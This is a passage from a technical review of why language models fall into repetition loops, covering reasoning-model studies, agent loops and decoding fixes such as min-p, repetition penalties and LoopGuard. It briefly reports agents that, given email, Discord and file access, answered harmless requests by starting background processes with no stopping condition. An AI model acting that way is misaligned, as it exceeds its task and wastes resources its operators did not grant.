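*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models write once they can't recall any more correct answers. It used 95 questions whose answers were well-known lists of at most 15 items, but the prompts asked for 25. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which have five. The study ran these prompts on models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, using greedy decoding, and labeled each item in the output as correct, invented or a repeat.

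The smaller Pythia models mostly repeated items, while the larger ones gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Pythia-6.9B changed in the same way during training. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, it mainly repeated itself, and with more training it recalled and invented more. Instruction-tuned models also repeated less and invented more than their base versions. One exception was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version often ended the list early or changed the subject.

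Part of this shift follows from the experiment's design. If a model must list 25 items and only five colors exist, every extra item has to be a repeat or an invention, so fewer repeats mean more inventions. But the pattern also appeared when the prompts didn't ask for a particular number of items. In that case, smaller Pythia models averaged 16.4 repeats and 2.9 inventions, while larger ones averaged 9.7 repeats and 6.2 inventions.

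Within a single list, models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Greater size seems to postpone repetition without removing it. Biographies showed a similar decline. Ivgi and colleagues measured the share of tokens that were distinct, which is 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens. In the biographies, weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while Llama 3 8B declined more slowly. Before repeating text exactly, the models often rephrased earlier sentences or changed one detail at a time.

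Ivgi and colleagues interpret repetition and invention as what a model falls back on when it lacks knowledge. They deliberately created that lack of knowledge and did not measure the models' uncertainty. Their interpretation still agrees with Mahaut and Franzon's account of natural loops as a fallback.

### Reasoning models brought loops back

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping only if it contained at least 20 copies of a 30-token string. Most of the models were distilled, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model, called the teacher.

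| Model | Teacher | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | OpenAI o3-mini, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

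Larger models looped less within each family, but size doesn't explain the differences between families.

The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3-1.5B, which loops 30% of the time, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, which loops 4% of the time. The teacher's reasoning text is full of restatement and backtracking, yet the teacher rarely gets stuck, so the training text alone doesn't explain the student's loops. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a major cause of looping is errors in learning, which are differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student ends up with.

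Harder problems produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, apparently because they often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) used a definition of looping that also covers semantic loops. It counted a failed attempt at an AIME 2025 problem as looping if the model kept resuming from a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failures for the 1.5B DeepSeek distillation and 52% for the 7B one. With nucleus sampling, the shares were still 48% and 38%, whereas the exact repetition that Pipis and colleagues counted had largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Random sampling may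 therefore remove the visible repetition from many outputs in which the model still returns to reasoning it has rejected.

Loops are also common when reasoning models write code. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models a limit of 32,000 tokens and used greedy decoding. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs reached the limit before any answer appeared, and 94% of all such outputs contained a loop. This is expected, since a greedy loop tends to run until something stops it. But of the outputs that reached an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning, 99% had no loop, so long reasoning evidently doesn't always involve looping. In the Qwen3 family, outputs without an answer became rarer on every benchmark as size increased from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters.

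### Hard steps lose to easy ones

How could a student loop when its teacher doesn't? Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms, and they call one of them risk aversion. Suppose that at a certain kind of decision the teacher goes back to an earlier point with probability p and otherwise takes the correct next step. The correct step is one of n possibilities, depending on the problem, and all n are equally common in training. If the student can't tell which one a given problem calls for, it has to use the same probabilities every time. Training pushes it toward those that minimize the average loss

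$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

Here $q_0$ is the student's probability of going back and $q_i$ is its probability of taking step i. The minimum is at

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities always moves forward. The student gives each of the five steps 0.14 and going back 0.3, so greedy decoding with the student's probabilities always goes back. This happens even with three possible steps, because each then gets about 0.23, which is still less than 0.3.

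The student still assigns a total probability of 0.7 to moving forward, but that total is split among several options. It loops because there is only one way to go back, and that option is more likely than any single way forward. "I don't know" was the top reply of early chatbots for the same reason.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a star graph, a small map in which a start point leads to a hub and five paths, each four steps long, lead out from the hub. The goal is at the end of one of these paths. The model receives the start, the goal and a scrambled list of connections, and has to write a walk from start to goal. The only choice of route is at the hub, where the model can find the right path only by looking ahead to where each one ends.

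The researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million example walks. At each step, a walk moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often alternated between the start and the hub. It reached the goal 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were two steps long, the model learned to choose correctly at the hub and almost never looped.

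A real reasoning trace shows a similar gap. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer to the AIME problem about pairs of letters, cut it just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found key insights into the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only 1 of the student's. These results match what risk aversion predicts, but they come from a single problem, and the insight counts rely on GPT-5's judgment.

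### The same mistake at every return

The other mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In a new set of training walks, the path from the hub was chosen at random. If it didn't end at the goal, the walk returned to the start and began again. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. Its top-ranked choice was the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time, and its second-ranked choice 60% of the time. If the errors were unrelated from visit to visit, both figures would be about 20%.

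Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path, so the model's preference for that path can't come from having taken it before. Small preferences like this one were enough to cause loops. The model visited its most-used path 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

The loop may not even require a learning error. If all five paths had a probability of exactly 0.2, greedy decoding with a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the same path every time. Greedy decoding therefore contributes at least as much to the loop as the student's mistakes do. In a variant, Pipis and colleagues made untried paths more likely in the training walks, so the student could learn to choose a different path each time. It then reached the goal every time without revisiting a path.

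In the AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept returning to the same contradiction. When Pipis and colleagues had its teacher continue from the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations. The student eventually got past the contradiction too, but then got stuck listing sums, repeating "7 + 5 + 5 = no". When the teacher continued from there, all five greedy continuations also got stuck. A model can therefore get stuck in a loop that another model has written, even if it wouldn't have started that loop itself.

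### What temperature hides

Sampling at a higher temperature gets the model out of most of these loops. Whether it also restores good performance depends on the size of the learning errors. The table compares the two star-graph experiments at a temperature of 1. In this version of the hard-choice experiment, the training walks sometimes explored a wrong path.

| | Hard choice at the hub | Five equally good choices |
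|---|---|---|
| Average length of a perfect student's walk | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Average length of the trained model's walk | 67.4 | 29.6 |
| Walks by the trained model that reach the goal | 72% | about 99% |

When the choices were equally good, the learned probabilities were nearly right, and sampling was effective against looping. With the hard choice, the model gave the correct path too little probability. The training walks took that path on half of their visits to the hub, so they needed two visits on average. A student that gives it a probability of only 0.14 needs about seven. Sampling lets such a student keep trying, but doesn't make the correct path any more likely on each try.

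OpenThinker3 mostly stops looping at high temperatures, but its solutions are still much longer than its teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

### Why a running loop is hard to leave

Neither mechanism explains why models become more certain as a loop continues. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect by making one training walk in 1,000 go back and forth between the start and the hub forever. The model's probability of going back then rose toward 1 as a loop went on, whereas it stayed near 0.3 without those walks in the training data.

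A student that had learned the training distribution perfectly would do much the same. An ordinary training walk goes from the start to the hub and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. It makes five such round trips in a row with a probability of about 0.0004, less than the 0.001 share of walks that are endless. The chance that a walk is endless is therefore 71% after five round trips and 92% after six. If only one walk in a million were endless, reaching the same probabilities would take four or five more round trips.

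Self-reinforcement may not be an error. The star graph shows that it could be accurate if a very small share of the training text repeats endlessly, but it doesn't show that this happens in large models.

Duan and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent 128, which gives a V-shaped curve. This works well in ordinary writing, but once repeated text fills the most recent tokens, the model attends to it more and more and bases its next prediction largely on copies. This fits the evidence on copying heads, but the study only observed attention and didn't change it, so it doesn't establish that the V shape keeps the loop going.

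Duan and colleagues also examined how loops begin. Just before the model began repeating statements, it used words such as "But" and "Wait" unusually often, and its attention to earlier uses of them increased. These words might destabilize the reasoning, as the researchers suggest, or the model might write them because it is already stuck. Loops of digits began differently. A long calculation can correctly produce a run of zeros, which fills the recent text with repetition before the model has made a mistake.

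A monitor that detected this change in the models' internal activations caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, typically about 40 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also flagged 24% to 34% of outputs that never looped.

### Does size help?

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. They used LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others require step-by-step logic, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

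| Model | Outputs with digit loops | Outputs with statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 25% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

Separating the two kinds of loop mostly resolves the contradiction. In both Qwen families, larger models produce statement loops less often, as they did on AIME, but digit loops don't decline with size and in Qwen3 become more common. Statement loops also occur mainly in reasoning models. Base and instruction-tuned models rarely produce them, but produce digit loops about as often as reasoning models do.

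The closed models from Google and Anthropic did much better than the open ones, though they ran at their default settings and the open models at a different one. Neither of the two looped on any AIME 2025 problem. Both are older models now, and LoopBench is far from normal use, so the 5% rates say little about how often today's leading models loop in practice. (Users have also shared self-critical loops from Gemini, but these are anecdotes and don't provide a rate.)

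The kind of text a model writes can matter as much as its size. At default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 7% of prose outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 16% of its structured outputs. For three other models, the rate on structured outputs ranged from 1% to 34%. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained to reason through 14 criteria before reviewing a story. Of 4,007 failed outputs, 3,551 contained semantic loops. About 96% of the loops occurred in three criteria, all of which involved lists, which give a model a format to copy and no obvious place to stop.

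### Transcribing documents

Models that transcribe page images can also loop, even though the correct text is in front of them, because they write one token at a time and some pages are themselves repetitive. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models sometimes stopped transcribing historical Uruguayan documents and produced repetitive or meaningless text instead, often where the page had long rows of dots or other repeated punctuation. A row of dots, like a run of zeros in a calculation, requires the model to repeat itself correctly and then stop at the right point.

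Even rare loops can waste a lot of computing time. A looping model doesn't produce the token that ends its output, so it continues until it reaches the length limit. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *DharmaOCR* that such a request occupies memory for a long time, leaving room for fewer other requests and slowing the whole system. In some of their tests, a single looping request nearly doubled the computing time and cost of a batch. Their transcription models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, looped on 0.20% and 0.40% of benchmark pages after training aimed specifically at preventing loops.

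### Agents that repeat their actions

An agent can loop in its actions as well as its words. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. The paper counts a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call even once and gets the same result. This is a much looser standard than 20 copies of a 30-token string, so the paper's rates will be higher.

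The main test was CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. Agents often have to summarize their history to fit it into the context window, and this made loops more common. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with summaries. Larger models looped less often with summaries than Qwen3-8B did, in 42.9% of runs for Qwen3-14B and 38.5% for Qwen3-32B.

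To find out why summaries matter, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in these runs and either kept or deleted the record of the agent's latest action. Qwen3-8B repeated that action 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Self-reinforcement would have the opposite effect, making repetition more likely when the record was kept. Many agent loops seem to begin because the agent no longer has a record of what it did. Missing records can't explain all of them, though, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

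Recent closed models also loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped the least of three Gemini models when it had its full history, but its looping rate was 2.9 times as high in runs that used summaries. That increase may be overstated, because the summary group included only runs long enough to need one, and those probably included the harder tasks. With summaries turned on, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Loops waste steps, which could lead to failure, but difficult tasks could also cause both the loops and the failures.

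*TIDE* (2026) reports that agents often repeat actions that have already failed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop rate of 32.0% in a game called Frozen Lake, and larger models from the same family looped significantly less. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents fell into conversational loops that used up computing resources. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

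An agent program can loop endlessly even when the model writes something new each time. The program calls the model, runs the tool it selects, returns the result and calls the model again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how this cycle can continue indefinitely if the programmer hasn't set an effective limit on turns, time or spending.

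## What stops loops, and what does it cost?

Most remedies change how the program picks each token and leave the model itself unchanged. Some limit which tokens can be drawn at random, and others lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Developers can also retrain the model, or detect a loop while it is running and stop it. Nearly every remedy has a drawback, because good writing also repeats words, names and whole phrases.

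### Restricting the random draw

Sampling from all tokens rarely produces loops, but it can pick improbable tokens that make the text incoherent. Four common rules exclude these improbable tokens. Each rule keeps some tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one at random.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable |
| Nucleus (top-p) | The smallest set of most probable tokens with a total probability of at least p |
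| Locally typical | Those whose surprise, $-\log p_i$, is closest to the average surprise H, added in order until their total probability reaches a set level |
| Min-p | Those with $p_i \geq b \, p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token and b is a setting such as 0.1 |

The table's definition of locally typical sampling follows *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024). *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) describes a variant that keeps every token whose surprise is within a fixed distance of H. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024).

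These rules are much better at preventing loops than ending them. Suppose token A would continue a repeated phrase and the other five tokens would lead elsewhere. The table shows nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and min-p with b = 0.1, first when the phrase has just begun to recur and then after several repetitions have made A much more probable.

| Token | Early | Early, nucleus | Early, min-p | Late | Late, nucleus | Late, min-p |
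|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

Early in the loop, nucleus sampling and min-p both leave a better-than-even chance of avoiding the repetition. Late in the loop, both keep only the repeating token, whereas sampling from all six tokens would still escape 5% of the time at this step. Nucleus sampling becomes greedy decoding whenever the top token's probability reaches p, and min-p does so whenever it exceeds 1/(1 + b), which is 0.91 when b is 0.1. If self-reinforcement pushes every token of a loop past these limits, the loop can't end.

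Locally typical sampling can exclude tokens for being too predictable, but this does not help late in a loop. In the early column, the average surprise is 2.16 bits, which is closer to B's 2.06 than to A's 1.25. If the required total probability is only 0.35, the rule keeps B and C and drops A, the most probable token. In the late column, the average falls to 0.39 bits and A is by far the closest, so the rule keeps only A.

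How often GPT-2 loops depends heavily on the sampling settings. Holtzman and colleagues found loops at the end of 0.78% of its outputs with top-k sampling at k = 40, and 8.86% when they also lowered the temperature to 0.7. They concluded that every random method starts to behave like greedy decoding if its settings are too strict.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p mainly for high temperatures and reported that it improved the quality and diversity of text. Their paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The table gives some of their results for the model Mistral 7B, as percentages of correct answers, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

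| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Min-p's largest advantages on the mathematics problems occur at temperatures where the model scores below the best result in the table, which comes from top-p at a temperature of 0.7. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Min-p's scores at temperatures of 2 and 3 therefore show that the model could still produce a readable answer, but they are not evidence of much scientific knowledge.

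Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) concluded in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that the evidence didn't support the claims made for min-p. The original human study had left out the ratings of ordinary sampling, a third of the scores collected. They compared min-p with ordinary and top-p sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures, using the full data for the high-diversity setting. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that min-p was significantly better in only one of the 12 comparisons.

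The critics also ran a large set of GSM8K tests on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They gave each method the same number of settings because min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p in the original comparisons by an AI judge. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions and that top-p did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p did better for two versions of Gemma 2.

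Nguyen and colleagues had claimed, based on a search for the term "min-p", that 54,000 software projects used the method, but they withdrew that claim. They say a second human study they ran supports their findings, but the critics disagree. Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing methods at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first.

The critics do accept that the data weakly suggest min-p has a benefit at high temperatures, though they add that all the methods perform worse there. None of these tests measured looping, so they don't show whether min-p prevents it any better than top-p.

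Min-p's effect depends on temperature if the program applies temperature first. Min-p then keeps every token whose raw score is within $t \ln(1/b)$ of the top score, where $t$ is the temperature and $b$ is the min-p setting. With b = 0.1, that is 2.3 points at a temperature of 1 and 6.9 points at a temperature of 3. If the program applies min-p first, the cutoff stays at 2.3 points. The two human studies of min-p used different orders. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues argue that top-k, top-p and min-p are all extremely sensitive to temperature, and they propose a rule based on raw scores.

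### Penalizing repeated tokens

A program can also make repetition less attractive, which works even with greedy decoding. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the repetition penalty for a model of that name. They wanted to avoid random sampling because it can pick a wrong answer even when the model ranks the right one first. A model that correctly favors Canberra as the capital of Australia will sometimes draw Melbourne. But always taking the top token leads to loops, so they divided the score of every token already generated by a penalty θ:

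$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{u_i}{t\,\theta_i}\right), \qquad \theta_i = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has appeared} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recommended θ is about 1.2. Suppose a repeated token has a score of 5 and a new one has a score of 4. At a temperature of 1, the repeated token is 2.7 times as probable as the new one. Dividing its score by 1.2 lowers it to 4.17, which makes it only about 1.2 times as probable. Greedy decoding would still choose the repeated token.

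The penalty's effect depends on the absolute size of the scores, although the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 15 and 14 give the same probabilities as 5 and 4. But dividing 15 by 1.2 gives 12.5, which puts the repeated token well behind the new one, while dividing 5 by 1.2 gives about 4.2, which leaves it ahead. Dividing a negative score would make a repeated token more probable, so many programs multiply negative scores by θ instead.

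The penalty is also the same after one occurrence as after fifty, so self-reinforcement can outgrow it. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, say this is why the penalty doesn't reliably stop loops. Raising θ is a poor solution because it also discourages spaces, periods and other tokens that every text needs. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which describes a Swedish model built on the same design, reports many repeated phrases without the penalty. With a stronger penalty, text lengths varied more, up to a point.

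Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the score instead of dividing it:

$$u_i' = u_i - \alpha_f c_i - \alpha_p [c_i > 0]$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times token i has appeared. The presence penalty $\alpha_p$ applies once, however often the token has appeared. The frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ applies again for every appearance, so it eventually overcomes any fixed lead the token has over the others.

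A frequency penalty also suppresses ordinary words in long texts, because it grows each time a word is used. If "the" makes up 5% of a 2,000-word chain of reasoning, it appears 100 times. A frequency penalty of 0.3 then lowers its score by 30 points, which cuts its odds against an unused word by a factor of about $10^{13}$. Ginart and colleagues show that, with this setting and greedy decoding, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated a token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another token and repeated that one.

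### Penalizing repeated phrases

Counting phrases instead of single tokens avoids some of this damage. The simplest method, n-gram blocking, forbids any token that would complete a run of n tokens already in the text. This prevents long verbatim loops, which must repeat some n-gram.

Blocking repeated sequences also rules out many correct sentences. If a program prevents any three-word sequence from appearing twice, an article can mention the "University of California" only once. The next time the model writes "University of", it has to choose a word other than "California", which can result in naming the wrong university.

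The DRY sampler ("don't repeat yourself"), created by Weidmann, uses a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. The program finds the longest match between the end of the text and an earlier passage, and looks at which token came next the first time. If the match is n tokens long, the program lowers that token's score by

$$m \cdot a^{\,n-\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the match length at which the penalty begins, m is the penalty at that length and a is how fast it grows. With common settings of m = 0.8, a = 1.75 and ℓ = 2, the penalty is 0.8 points for a two-token match, 4.3 for five tokens and 70 for ten. Few tokens lead the alternatives by 70 points, so the penalty soon breaks a verbatim loop. Short phrases can still recur because their penalty is small. Users can also list tokens that interrupt a match, such as line breaks and quotation marks, so that the standard layout of a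 dialogue doesn't count as repetition.

The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty of Ginart and colleagues uses the same kind of compression as gzip, which replaces repeats with pointers, to decide how repetitive a token is. A pointer to a match of length L, at a distance of D tokens, takes

$$\log_2 L + \log_2 D + 1$$

bits. A token with no match takes $\log_2 V + 1$ bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. At each step, the program works out how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, $\Delta_i$, and changes the token's score to

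$$u_i' = u_i + \alpha \Delta_i$$

For example, with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a repeated passage already ten tokens long, extending the match to 11 tokens at the same distance adds only 0.14 bits, while a token with no match adds 18 bits. With α = 0.1, the unmatched token gains almost 1.8 points on the repeated one, so the ratio of its probability to the repeated token's becomes about six times as large.

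Ginart and colleagues report that the LZ penalty let open reasoning models use greedy decoding without looping or losing ability. With the standard repetition and frequency penalties, loop rates reached 4% or more. The LZ penalty is based on a fixed-length window of recent text, so common words don't keep getting less probable as the text grows. But it adds some computation at every step, and Ginart and colleagues expect it to do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

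### When the right text repeats

All these penalties apply to text that has appeared before, even when it should appear again. This matters most in structured text. A table needs the same separators in every row, and data records need the same field names. A program may call one function many times, and renaming a variable halfway through would break it.

Names and quotations cause a similar problem. In a biography, a penalty on a surname makes the model more likely to use a different one. DRY's penalty grows so quickly that it makes copying a long quotation from the prompt almost impossible unless some token interrupts the match. With the settings above, the penalty for copying the next token after a 20-token match would be about 19,000 points.

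Chen and Wang found loops mainly in structured output, but a repetition penalty is also most likely to block the right token in that kind of text. A setting that works well for stories can therefore work badly for code or data.

### Comparing candidates

Contrastive methods give each candidate token a second score and choose the token with the best balance. Su and colleagues introduced contrastive search, which looks at the model's internal representation of each candidate. From the k most probable tokens, it picks the token v with the highest value of

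$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v) - \alpha \max_j s(h_v, h_j)$$

Here $h_v$ is the representation the model would have after adding v, $h_j$ is the representation of an earlier token, and s is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose α is 0.6, a repeated token has a probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95, and a new token has a probability of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.3. The repeated token scores −0.21 and the new one −0.16, so the method picks the new token and leaves the loop without any random choice. However, the model has to process every candidate before choosing one.

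Su and colleagues originally attributed loops to a defect in these representations. In GPT-2, the representations of different tokens in the same text were almost parallel, with similarities above 0.95. They argued that this similarity leads to repetition, and they trained the model to make its representations more distinct before using contrastive search.

Later that year, Su and Nigel Collier tested models in 16 languages and found the crowding only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. Contrastive search worked well on the other models without extra training. Loops occur in many other models too, so crowding can't be a general explanation for them. Contrastive search can still work, because it penalizes similarity to earlier text whatever the reason for the repetition.

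Contrastive decoding, introduced by Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, compares two models instead. It scores each token by how much more probable a strong model finds it than a weak one does:

$$\log p_{\text{strong}}(v) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

The method assumes that weak models share the faults of strong ones, including repetition, but to a greater degree. If the strong model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.5 and the weak model gives it 0.6, the ratio of strong to weak is 0.83. A new token with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05 has a ratio of 6, so the method selects it instead.

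On its own, this score would reward very improbable tokens if the weak model gave them even lower probabilities. The method therefore scores only tokens to which the strong model gives at least a set fraction of its top probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is the same test as min-p. It also has the same weakness inside a loop, because once the repeated token is probable enough, no other token passes and the comparison with the weak model has no effect.

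### Training against repetition

Unlikelihood training, from Welleck and colleagues, adds a second term to the usual likelihood loss. This term lowers the probability of a set C of unwanted tokens:

$$-\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

In the token-level version, C contains every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one. The penalty is small when the model gives an unwanted token a low probability and rises steeply as that probability approaches 1. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99.

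The token-level version trains on human text, which doesn't include the loops the model itself would write. The sequence-level version has the model continue a passage, then penalizes the tokens in any repeated four-token sequence. Welleck and colleagues tested both on Wikipedia text with greedy decoding.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams in output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 |
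| Token-level | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Training on the model's own mistakes reduced repetition more than the token-level version did, without making the model worse at predicting real text. The token-level version discourages earlier words even where a writer could reasonably reuse them.

More recent work uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Cardoso and colleagues applied one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to models that transcribe documents. For a page x, a preferred transcription $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

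$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the preferred transcription gains probability relative to the rejected one.

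Cardoso and colleagues had four models transcribe 23,726 pages, added each page's reference transcription and used another model to score the results. From these they selected 49,170 pairs, keeping looping outputs as the rejected examples whenever possible. They tested the trained models on 496 other pages. The table converts their percentages into numbers of looping pages and compares each model before and after DPO. Both versions had already received ordinary training on transcriptions.

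| Model | Looping pages before DPO | Looping pages after DPO | Quality score before | Quality score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

(The paper gives two different figures for olmOCR after DPO, 0.40% and 0.60%.)

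Loops became less common in all five models, and quality fell noticeably in only one. Most of the counts are small, so the drop of nearly 88% for Nanonets means seven fewer pages with loops. The preference pairs also trained the models to transcribe more accurately, so without a comparison that left out the looping examples, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rejecting loops.

Ordinary training on good examples doesn't reliably prevent loops. Before any training on these documents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on three pages. After training on correct transcriptions, it looped on 16, even though its quality score rose from 0.549 to 0.819.

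### Removing the loop from memory

A program can also intervene once a loop begins. The simplest option is to stop and try again, perhaps with different settings or another model. Restarting discards the work done so far and uses more computing time.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the repeated text from the model's key-value cache and lets the model continue. This cache stores the numbers that a transformer's attention heads need for each earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Deleting a token's entry prevents later tokens from attending to it, even though the token remains in the visible output.

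LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its original size.
- The top token's probability has exceeded 0.9 for at least six steps in a row.

It acts only if at least two of these signs are present and a further check confirms that the output has stalled or its ending is repeating. It then keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent text with the repeated passages removed. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

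Xu and colleagues tested this on LoopBench, their two sets of prompts designed to cause loops. (The LoopBench of Duan and colleagues is a different test.) In one set, the model has to write data records based on news articles, and in the other it has to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 2,500 tokens. The table also includes H2O, a method that saves memory by keeping the tokens that received the most attention.

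| Task and model | Loop rate, full cache | Loop rate, H2O | Loop rate, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
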